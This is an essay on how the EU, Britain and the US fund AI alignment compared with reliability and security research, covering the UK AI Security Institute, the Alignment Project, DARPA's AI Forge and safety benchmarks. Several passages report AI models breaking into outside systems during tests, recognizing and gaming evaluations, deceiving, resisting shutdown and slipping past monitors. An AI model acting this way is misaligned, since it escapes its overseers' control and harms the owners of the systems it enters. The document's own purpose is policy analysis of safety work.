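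Someone who doubts that labels matter could argue that the EU would have begun with products whatever it called the subject. The EU can pass laws only under powers that its treaties give it. It based the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonize national rules so that the single market works. Safety requirements for goods are a familiar use of that power. Article 114 would also have been the obvious legal basis for a law called "reliable AI" or "aligned AI".

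The Act's legal basis explains its form well. Even the definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market, and the duties fall on companies that put models on that market. But the legal basis did not force lawmakers to leave alignment out in 2021, since they later added Article 55 under the same power. The omission had more to do with the decision to classify AI by its use and the little attention general-purpose models received at the time. The phrase "trustworthy AI" cannot explain the change either, since it was used both before and after Article 55 was added.

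The market basis leaves one gap that matters for alignment, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Signatories to the Code are also expected to manage risks during development, which helps with models they intend to sell. But a model that a company only uses internally appears to fall outside the definition, even if it is the company's most capable. Anthropic's internal research model played a part in the 2026 incidents, which shows that a model can create risks for other people before anyone sells it.

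## Britain: what changed when the safety institute became a security institute

Britain has no equivalent of Article 55. Its government relies on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body that has tested advanced models since November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on their goodwill.

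Britain's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, so its work can be compared before and after the name change. If labels affect attention and funding, alignment should have received less of both after the change, because most people understand security as protection against human attackers.

### Which subjects left and which stayed

The original institute worked mainly on severe risks. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) gives two examples: the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and humanity losing control of AI. The founding plans also covered harms to society, such as bias. Everyday reliability, such as whether a medical program misreads an X-ray, was never the institute's main focus. The renaming therefore can't show whether work on reliability displaced work on alignment in Britain, but it might show whether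 work on security did.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a person using AI to do harm. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ministers added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

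Kyle's examples left out loss of control, but he raised it in a statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter (reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, 2025). Citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, he said risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves".

| Subject | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
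| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | New criminal misuse team |
| Persuasion by AI | Included, as a harm to society | Included |
| Bias | Included, as a harm to society | Dropped |

Persuasion is the least obvious research topic that the AI Security Institute kept. In October 2026 its home page still featured its study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*.

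The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, described the change as continuity, saying the focus had been on security "from the start". Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, saw a pivot from safety to national security. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes both men. Hogarth was right about weapons, but his account doesn't explain why the institute had to drop bias. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to a new partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of AI.

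Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* noted that a narrower definition might leave out work on ethical concerns such as bias, and in Britain it did. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted bias research to compete with other safety research on how much harm it could prevent, but ministers removed it without making that comparison.

### An alignment fund at a security institute

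In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. The project offered grants for research on alignment, interpretability, and controlling models that might be misaligned. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, said progress on alignment was too slow for the pace of AI development. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the fund, worth about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The count was narrow, and Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder, but the comparison suggests the British fund was large for its field.

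By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries from more than 800 applications, with an average grant of around £450,000. The number of applicants weakens the idea that alignment receives little money because few researchers want to work on it. Many proposals may have been poor or only loosely about alignment. But if even a tenth of the roughly 740 rejected applications deserved an average grant, funding them would have cost another £33 million, more than the whole first round.

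The institute describes the subject in security terms. In the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, applicants find two research questions:

- how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even if the systems attempt them;
- how to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who advises the fund, uses the same phrase to define the general goal of alignment. Under this wording, whether a problem counts as alignment depends on how severe the harm is. Claude Mythos 5, which entered a company's database during a test, would clearly count. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again also has the wrong goal, but it threatens nobody's security. A researcher could still study its fault as a small model of a dangerous one.

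The question about prevention also explains why alignment work could continue under the new name. Security engineers already know how to plan against adversaries with particular goals, abilities and knowledge, and they can treat a misaligned model as one. They might isolate its network, limit its permissions or have another program monitor it. These methods reduce the danger without changing the model's goals, so some of the fund's projects may be closer to security than to alignment by Lin and colleagues' definitions. The question about design, however, is an alignment question in the ordinary sense.

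The institute gave applicants more freedom than NSF, which returned any proposal that lacked a definition of safety and a way to measure it. The institute lists problems for many disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and welcomes proposals on others. Theoretical work could fit this agenda even if it offered no measurable guarantee.

The government also argued for the fund on grounds other than security. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers presented alignment as a way to build public trust and remove a barrier to adopting AI. On the fund's home page, the AI Security Institute defines alignment more broadly, as developing systems that operate according to human goals without unintended or harmful behavior. The officials who raised the money could therefore offer each backer the reason most likely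 to appeal.

### Who paid for the Alignment Project

Only part of the £27 million is British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the increase since the launch. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, several smaller philanthropies and investors, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The government did not say in its announcement how much each of these gave, so the taxpayer's share is unknown.

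For donors who care about alignment, this arrangement is safer than NSF's program, in which most projects were reliability research. The same break-even calculation works for the British fund. Suppose outside donors supplied half the £27 million and would otherwise have spent all of that half on alignment, while the government would have spent none of its half on alignment. The fund would then break even if half its money went to alignment. It should exceed that share easily if control and interpretability count as alignment, but perhaps only narrowly if they do not.

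The fund may still have added less than £27 million to the field. OpenAI and Anthropic already do alignment research and might have spent the money on their own teams, and Schmidt Sciences funds alignment research elsewhere. But a company that funds university research supports people it does not employ and results it does not control, so even money moved from an internal team may pay for different research.

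The fund has grown, but its future is uncertain. In February 2026, the government promised a second round for that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute had told researchers in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. Irving now leads Resolution, the alignment organization with the large grant from Coefficient Giving. His departure may have made another round harder to run, and Resolution's money may have made it seem less urgent, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

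### The institute's smaller grants and Safeguarded AI

The institute also ran two smaller grant programs. Before the renaming, in May 2024, the government announced £8.5 million in systemic-safety grants for protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and failures in finance or healthcare. The £5 million Challenge Fund opened just after the renaming, in March 2025, and covered safeguards, control, alignment and society's resilience to AI.

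AISI's grants shifted toward alignment after it became a security institute, the opposite of what the names would predict. It had originally offered outside researchers money mainly for resilience. After the renaming, it first listed alignment as one of four subjects, then gave it a fund more than three times the size of the systemic-safety program. The new name didn't necessarily cause the shift. The institute was only about six months old when the government announced the first grants, and it may have added alignment later simply because it had hired people who could judge the proposals.

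A different body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs Britain's biggest related program, Safeguarded AI. ARIA funds ambitious, risky research, and it announced £59 million for the program in 2024. The original idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a mathematical model of the world to check whether another AI's actions were safe. Researchers would write a safety specification, and the gatekeeper would prove that the controlling system met it.

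Such a proof is only as good as its world model and its specification, as Russell and colleagues had warned about verification in general. The £59 million Safeguarded AI program therefore cannot be classed simply as alignment work. It would have protected strongly against systems whose unwanted behavior someone could describe in advance, whatever their goals, but it would not have found a mistake in the description.

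By September 2026, ARIA had changed the aim from verifying AI systems to using AI to verify other systems, which might include the software of a power station. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the goal is for fleets of AI agents to "model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems", and so make society more resilient. ARIA was also inviting applications for a cybersecurity track.

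Some of the original work continues. An Oxford team is developing formal certification for AI agents, and others are building mathematical languages for writing specifications. ARIA lists "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", a project led by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of alignment, as closed. But it also lists several projects on probability and programming languages as closed, and some may just have reached their planned end, so the closures alone are poor evidence that ARIA turned against alignment.

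The new aim is better evidence of a move toward security. If the whole remaining budget went to it, a program once about dangerous AI would mainly protect other technology. The institute's new name can't have caused this directly, because ARIA kept its own name and the program's. A more likely reason is that AI became much better at writing proofs and finding software flaws, which made it practical to verify ordinary software on a large scale.

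### The October 2026 package

On October 24, 2026, four days before the annual budget, the Treasury announced its largest set of commitments in this area. The items under "AI Security" in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) total £415 million.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (£100 million); surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
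| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defense, including a £25 million fund for companies |

The Treasury did not earmark any of the £415 million for alignment. The institute can spend part of its £120 million on alignment, since the description of that money includes research and ways to reduce risks. Repeating the whole Alignment Project would cost 22.5% of the institute's new funding, or 6.5% of the package. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, so it cannot be compared with the institute's earlier annual budgets.

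The biosecurity and cyber items total £295 million, or 71% of the package. They fund defences against biological threats and hackers, often using AI. None would change any AI system's goals, and most would not make an AI system more reliable or harder to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, more than seven times the size of the Alignment Project.

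Newspapers still labelled much of this spending "AI safety". Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described the plans as an expansion of funding for AI safety, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, wrote of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. Within the security package, only the institute's funding might pay for work on making AI systems behave as intended, and nobody outside the government knows how much of it will. Readers of this coverage could easily conclude that Britain had greatly increased its spending on that work.

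This looks like displacement, but the evidence is weak. The Treasury may have compared alignment research with a biosecurity laboratory and preferred the laboratory. Or it may never have considered a separate alignment item, because it assumed the institute would cover the subject. Only in the second case would the grouping have affected the decision. Officials' draft budgets could show which happened, for example if they recorded that the institute had requested a second alignment fund and the Treasury had merged it into the general grant.

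### Loss of control as a security problem

Twelve days before the package, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, to deal with loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and officials were studying how to collect reports of near misses.

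Misalignment had lacked a route into law, and a cybersecurity bill provides one that Parliament was already using. But the measures deal with the consequences of misalignment. A hospital would be safer if it could isolate its network from a runaway agent or learn from near misses elsewhere, but it still would not know why the agent had acted as it did.

In a letter dated November 29, 2026, the institute stated the alignment problem more bluntly than the national research plans had. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

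They argue that AI companies are handing more of their research to AI while people are finding it harder to check what the models do. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. When Astra reviewed records of another model's behavior, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the other model's written reasoning. The monitor that Anthropic tried on Mythos 5 had the same weakness. If both trends continue, development will speed up while oversight gets worse.

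De Zoete and Burnikell believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but called themselves "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement with four principles: human control at every level, openness from developers, independent verification, and AI that serves the public. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI. Human control is what alignment researchers are trying to achieve, but none of the four principles includes funding for research into how to achieve it. The letter came a month after the budget, so the government had not yet had a chance to respond with funding.

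Parliament was also concentrating on rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on "AI safety and security" published 11 days before the letter, examines ten gaps in British regulation. These include the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop dangerous development, and the lack of controls on models that companies use only internally. Rules on internal use would cover models that the EU AI Act largely misses. Like the EU's Code of Practice, most measures to fill these gaps could work without an agreed test for a model's goals.

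The institute may have more influence on alignment through technical standards, since international committees have not yet written any requirement about unintended goals. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said in October that the institute would take a significant role in these standards. Faisal reports that it plans to publish proposals before a G20 meeting on December 14 and 15. A security institute could directly fill the gap in the standards with a requirement that developers search for unintended goals and have outsiders check the search.

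### How much the name explains

Alignment remained part of the institute's work after the renaming. The institute still covered loss of control, a dedicated alignment fund followed within months, and the directors raised the problem with the prime minister. The new name may have affected bias research, but ministers explicitly excluded that work and could have done so while keeping the word "safety". The October package better supports the theory that security displaced alignment, since most of the new money went to biosecurity and cyber defense.

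Even there, the rapid growth in AI's abilities over the same period could account for the result. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. Task length nearly triples in a year if it doubles every eight months, and grows more than fivefold if it doubles every five. Any government watching those figures would probably have spent more on cyber defense, whatever its institute was called.

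In summer 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI entered real systems during tests, which gave ministers another reason to act. The models had shown both bad judgment and an ability to get through weak defenses, so the incidents could support spending on either problem. A Treasury official with a few weeks to prepare a budget could fund stronger defenses more quickly than a solution to bad judgment, which nobody has yet.

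The institute also moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, and now has more than 100 technical experts. Jade Leung became its vice-chair in September 2026 and also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A new prime minister and chancellor had also taken office. Any of these changes could have altered what the institute studied or how much money it received.

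Comparing Britain's institute with those that kept the old name can remove some of this uncertainty. The US government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, but Canada and Australia did not, and their AI safety institutes both joined the Alignment Project. Britain's renamed institute ran the fund, though all three countries faced the same rise in AI's abilities. The size of the Canadian and Australian contributions is unknown, and they may have joined mainly because Britain had already set it up. Still, their participation suggests that having staff who could design and manage an alignment program mattered more than the institute's name.

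## The United States: alignment questions funded as reliability and national security

The US government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute about four months after Britain did. A year later it launched a research program that lists alignment problems under "reliable performance" and mainly serves military and intelligence agencies. The program is a test of whether alignment research can gain from a heading that mentions neither alignment nor safety, and of what the research may have to give up in return.

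### From safety institute to standards center

On the day Britain announced a new name for its AI safety institute, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, predicted that US officials might be tempted to copy it. The group did not object to a new name, but it was concerned that an institute might study only misuse. It wanted the US institute to keep working on technical risks inherent in AI systems too, and pointed out that models had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down.

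Officials considered keeping the word "safety" in the agency's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that new name in late May 2025, along with a draft press release that left the agency's responsibilities largely unchanged. Within days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick still talked about safety. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him that same week saying that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and that the government would answer without regulating. In an advocacy group's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as the same core mission under a new name.

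The center's list of duties is narrower than that suggests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the agency's latest name, the center helps companies improve the security of their systems and tests for abilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not among the examples, and an unintended goal is hard to demonstrate before it has done damage. The duties mention hidden behavior only in adversaries' systems, which the center checks for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". An American model that had learned a hidden goal by accident would not clearly fall under these duties.

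The center's staff have gone somewhat beyond the list. Their research blog includes a post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which is closely related to specification gaming. They have also worked on NIST guidance about preparing for incidents during training and testing, the setting in which Claude entered outside companies' systems.

Lack of money and staff probably limits this work more than the name does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicize the center's findings, while others think it could bring more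 prominence and perhaps more funding.

### What the AI Forge challenges ask for

The larger opportunity for alignment research came from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It recommended a technology program to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The plan gave the lead to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, with CAISI and NSF as partners.

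DARPA and NSF launched the program, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026. They had chosen its subjects after a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of the plan's three areas.

In the guide's second area, "AI Control: Ensuring Reliable Performance", DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is nearly a definition of alignment. An official who read only the area's title would expect work on malfunctions. In the first control challenge, DARPA separates ordinary software bugs from "failures of intent". It names two causes, goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization, and describes both much as alignment researchers do. The third challenge adds "internal misalignment",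 in which an agent's learned goals diverge from what its operator intends.

DARPA presents these as problems with systems that agencies want to use soon, whereas the alignment paragraph in the 2016 research plan covered only hypothetical future machines.

This table sorts the challenges by the main problem researchers are supposed to solve. "Several" means the same work would help with more than one problem.

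| Area | Task for researchers | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability 1 | Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions | Several |
| Interpretability 2 | Trace failures that develop over many steps | Reliability |
| Interpretability 3 | Automate explanations and check that they are faithful | Several |
| Interpretability 4 | Reconstruct how agents form goals, plan and use tools | Several |
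| Interpretability 5 | Check scientific results that surpass human expertise | Reliability (doubtful) |
| Control 1 | Make models follow people's intent and ask when unsure | Alignment |
| Control 2 | Record where every component of a system came from | Reliability (doubtful) |
| Control 3 | Contain agents that may have the wrong goals | Alignment (doubtful) |
| Control 4 | Correct agents that depart from their operator's intent | Alignment (doubtful) |
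| Control 5 | Predict real-world behavior from tests | Several |
| Robustness 1 | Withstand corrupted training data | Security |
| Robustness 2 | Defend against attackers who adapt | Security |
| Robustness 3 | Protect groups of agents when some are compromised | Security |
| Robustness 4 | Protect systems that keep learning in use | Security |
| Robustness 5 | Measure resistance to attack | Security |

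Security has the most challenges, with five. Alignment and reliability have three each, and four serve several problems. Classifying the doubtful cases differently could change this order. Checking scientific results counts as reliability here because the aim is correct output, but DARPA also asks for scalable oversight, one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues listed. Recording components is also a doubtful case because it would catch accidental changes as well as tampering.

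The alignment count depends most on whether containment counts as alignment. A sandbox (a sealed environment that limits what an agent can do) is useful because the agent may have the wrong goal, but neither a sandbox nor most ways of interrupting an agent at work change that goal. The stricter rule applied earlier to NSF's safe-AI awards required work on the goals themselves. Under that rule, only Control 1 is clearly an alignment challenge. Interpretability 4 would count in part because it deals with how agents form goals, and Control 5 would count in part because it includes tests for deception and "goal drift".

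An applicant to AI Forge can choose a challenge whose description begins with the problem of wrong goals, and evaluators would find it hard to reject such a proposal as off topic. Even one such challenge is more than NSF's earlier call offered, which mentioned unintended objectives only as an example.

DARPA still requires methods proposed for Control 1 to come with "robust tests and indicators" that give people verifiable evidence that a model adheres to its operator's intent. A researcher could meet this requirement by testing whether a model stops and asks for guidance when its instructions conflict. Someone looking for goals that nobody has thought of would have the same trouble as under NSF's rules, because there would be no stated property to verify. The control area's final challenge at least makes that trouble a research subject, since DARPA acknowledges that capable agents can learn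 to recognize a test and game it.

The program changed quickly. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the website that hosts the program's forum, lists nine challenges for the second cycle. Three of them concern control, the same one-third share as before, including one on verifying that a system remains steerable when its objectives change. Robustness fell from five challenges to two. A new area, AI Assurance, has two challenges, on checking scientific output and on justifying continued trust in a system. If the headings are a fair guide, security became a smaller part of the program while control kept its share.

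### Money, eligibility and awards

DARPA's program page gives no total budget. In its request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected "several" projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million each, including labor and overhead but not computing power, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

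The ceiling of $1.5 million per award is generous by academic standards. It is the same as the maximum for NSF's larger safe-AI grants, which had to last up to four years, and seven projects at that level would cost more than the standards center's annual budget. If "several" means ten awards a year, DARPA would spend up to $15 million, 50% more than NSF planned to spend each year on safe AI. If it means four, the total would be up to $6 million.

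The program's rules shape what researchers are likely to propose:

- Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge.
- Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the program's governing council.
- Principal investigators and their co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents.
- Teams are expected to release their results under permissive open-source licenses.

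Because AI Forge accepts only one abstract per institution in each cycle, a university with a strong security group and a smaller alignment group has to choose between them before DARPA sees either proposal. If most choose the larger group, DARPA will receive few alignment proposals. AI Forge had 129 participating institutions in late August 2026, so they could submit at most 129 abstracts in a cycle. Britain's Alignment Project, where alignment proposals did not compete with security proposals, drew more than 800 applications.

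Twelve months is also short for exploratory work. A team could build and test a better monitor in that time, but it would struggle to develop a theory of how goals form during training. The demonstration also favors work with something to show, which is the measurable part of the job in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Researchers can apply again about every six months, which helps, but DARPA revises its challenges just as often, so a team cannot count on its subject staying on the list.

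The forum's website showed no active projects in late August, and the first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. Without a list of winners, the challenges are evidence of what officials wanted but not of what they bought. NSF's experience is a reason for caution, because its call named unintended objectives but no first-round summary described a plan to study them.

### The White House accord

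The administration also treated alignment as a security matter in its dealings with companies. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, but an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The order also set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

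After reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, President Trump asked companies to police themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading for anyone who knows the older debate about machines that surpass people, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

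It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the government's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | Commitment | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Not specified |
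| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Not specified |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan for technical controls | Alignment and security |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Alignment and security |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Depends on the standards |

The controls are the only part with a stated subject. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The second phrase describes almost exactly what Claude did in the summer's tests. The statement also refers to alignment more directly than any of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

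The stated purpose is narrow, however. It may not cover a model that tampers with the tests that grade its code, which is an alignment fault but need not involve a system the model was not supposed to use. A company could also meet a standard written in these terms by monitoring its networks for intrusions, without investigating why a model tried to get out. Ordinary reliability is covered only where a malfunction leads to unexpected access, such as when a misconfigured test environment leaves the internet open. The statement does not mention attacks by people.

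Much will depend on how specific the January standards are. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning than when it could not. Both versions would meet a standard that merely required a monitor, so a more useful standard would require the monitor to catch a set share of known violations, which an auditor could check. The companies will set these standards themselves. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and by early November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

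### Better access, on military terms

Some people who care about alignment welcomed AI Forge. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, shared DARPA's announcement and called the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military use. This is a practical advantage because a method for detecting wrong goals only protects people once someone with a dangerous system adopts it, and defense agencies will have such systems.

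Researchers would also gain access to advanced models and the computing power to study them. Matthew Marge, who manages the program, argues in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) that neither companies nor universities can easily do research that needs both massive scale and deep, mission-focused work. The work has to qualify as fundamental research and the program favors open-source results, so secrecy is less of a problem than one might expect from a military funder.

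The agenda is a more serious concern, because 11 of the 13 government sponsors are military or intelligence bodies. The other two are NSF and the standards center. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF described the program as connecting university research with "the use cases surfaced by the intelligence community". The challenges came from a workshop that brought together companies and government, and universities could respond once DARPA had published them.

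The fourth robustness challenge, on continual learning, reflects the sponsors' needs. In continual learning, a system keeps learning from new data while in use. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to protect the learning process from attackers. But a system that keeps learning could acquire a new goal even without an attacker. A researcher who suspected that some systems should never learn while in use could not make that case under this challenge.

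DARPA sets similar conditions for control research. It wants sandboxes that do not reduce "mission effectiveness" and interventions that do not reduce "mission performance". This is reasonable for a customer who will not buy a tool that makes its systems useless, but some safeguards have to be slow or restrictive, and these conditions give researchers less reason to propose them. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute complained in 2022 that federal plans never specified whose values a system should serve. In AI Forge, DARPA measures success against the operator's intent, which answers that complaint but does not address whether a system that faithfully serves its operator is good for everyone else.

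How much these conditions harm alignment research depends on what the government would otherwise have funded. NSF's safe-AI program had funding only for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 its grant holders were still asking for a successor. AI Forge is a gain, even though military needs shape it, if the government would otherwise have funded no research on control. But it may have replaced an open civilian program if NSF would have run one. The plan puts DARPA in charge, which makes it more likely that this administration would otherwise have funded no such research, but only budget documents could show whether NSF gave up other plans.

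DARPA already has some useful evidence about what universities want to study. In its request for information, it asked every university to rank interpretability, control and adversarial robustness by interest and explain why, and nearly 130 responded. DARPA promised not to release the submissions publicly, but it could publish the totals without naming anyone. If universities ranked control highly but then submitted few abstracts on it, the limit of one abstract per institution would be a likely cause. If they submitted many and DARPA funded few, the cause would be DARPA's selection. Nobody outside NSF could establish whether selection had the same effect in its safe-AI program.

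## Whether reliability and security research also serves alignment

If research on reliability or security also helps with alignment, some of the money spent on it served alignment too. The White House assumed something like this in 2016, when it held that nearly the same policies would suit present and long-term risks. The evidence supports the assumption for some methods, especially interpretability and adversarial testing, but not for reliability research in general. Some training that makes a model more dependable at its tasks may also make it more likely to pursue the wrong goal.

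### What safety benchmarks measure

Researchers can look for an overlap by comparing models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This number captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation,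 and −100% the reverse order. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

The table gives some of their results for chat models. In every row, a higher score means safer behavior.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
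| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on oversight | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 33% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

More capable models scored higher on tests of knowledge, including knowledge of ethics, but lower on both tests of how they tend to behave in ethical matters. Ren and colleagues cautiously suggest this distinction between knowledge and behavior, and advise researchers to measure each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of guessing it.

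Ren and colleagues classify MT-Bench under alignment, but people prefer competent answers, so a high score is little evidence of a model's goals. The 79% correlation is therefore weak evidence that making models more capable also aligns them. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that if the failures that worry alignment researchers persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks do not measure them.

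The study compares each benchmark with capability and not with the other benchmarks, but its figures still limit how two benchmarks can be related. If two rankings have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the same third ranking, their correlation with each other must lie in the range

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

Given the figures for TruthfulQA (0.812), which Ren and colleagues consider close to a plain accuracy test, and sycophancy (−0.668), the correlation between the two must lie between about −0.98 and −0.11. The more accurate of these 26 models must therefore have tended to be more sycophantic. A funder could not have used rising accuracy as a sign that sycophancy was declining, although this pattern does not prove that teaching a model facts makes it flatter people.

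Calibration is a clearer case of reliability work. When a well-calibrated weather model forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. The standard measure of calibration error had little correlation with capability, so developers can't expect to fix calibration just by building larger models. The Brier score, another common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with capability because it also depends on accuracy. A funder that set a target for the Brier score could pay for a more capable model and record the result as a gain in safety.

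Calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Following instructions is part of what many people mean by alignment, so a gain in alignment can come with a loss of reliability.

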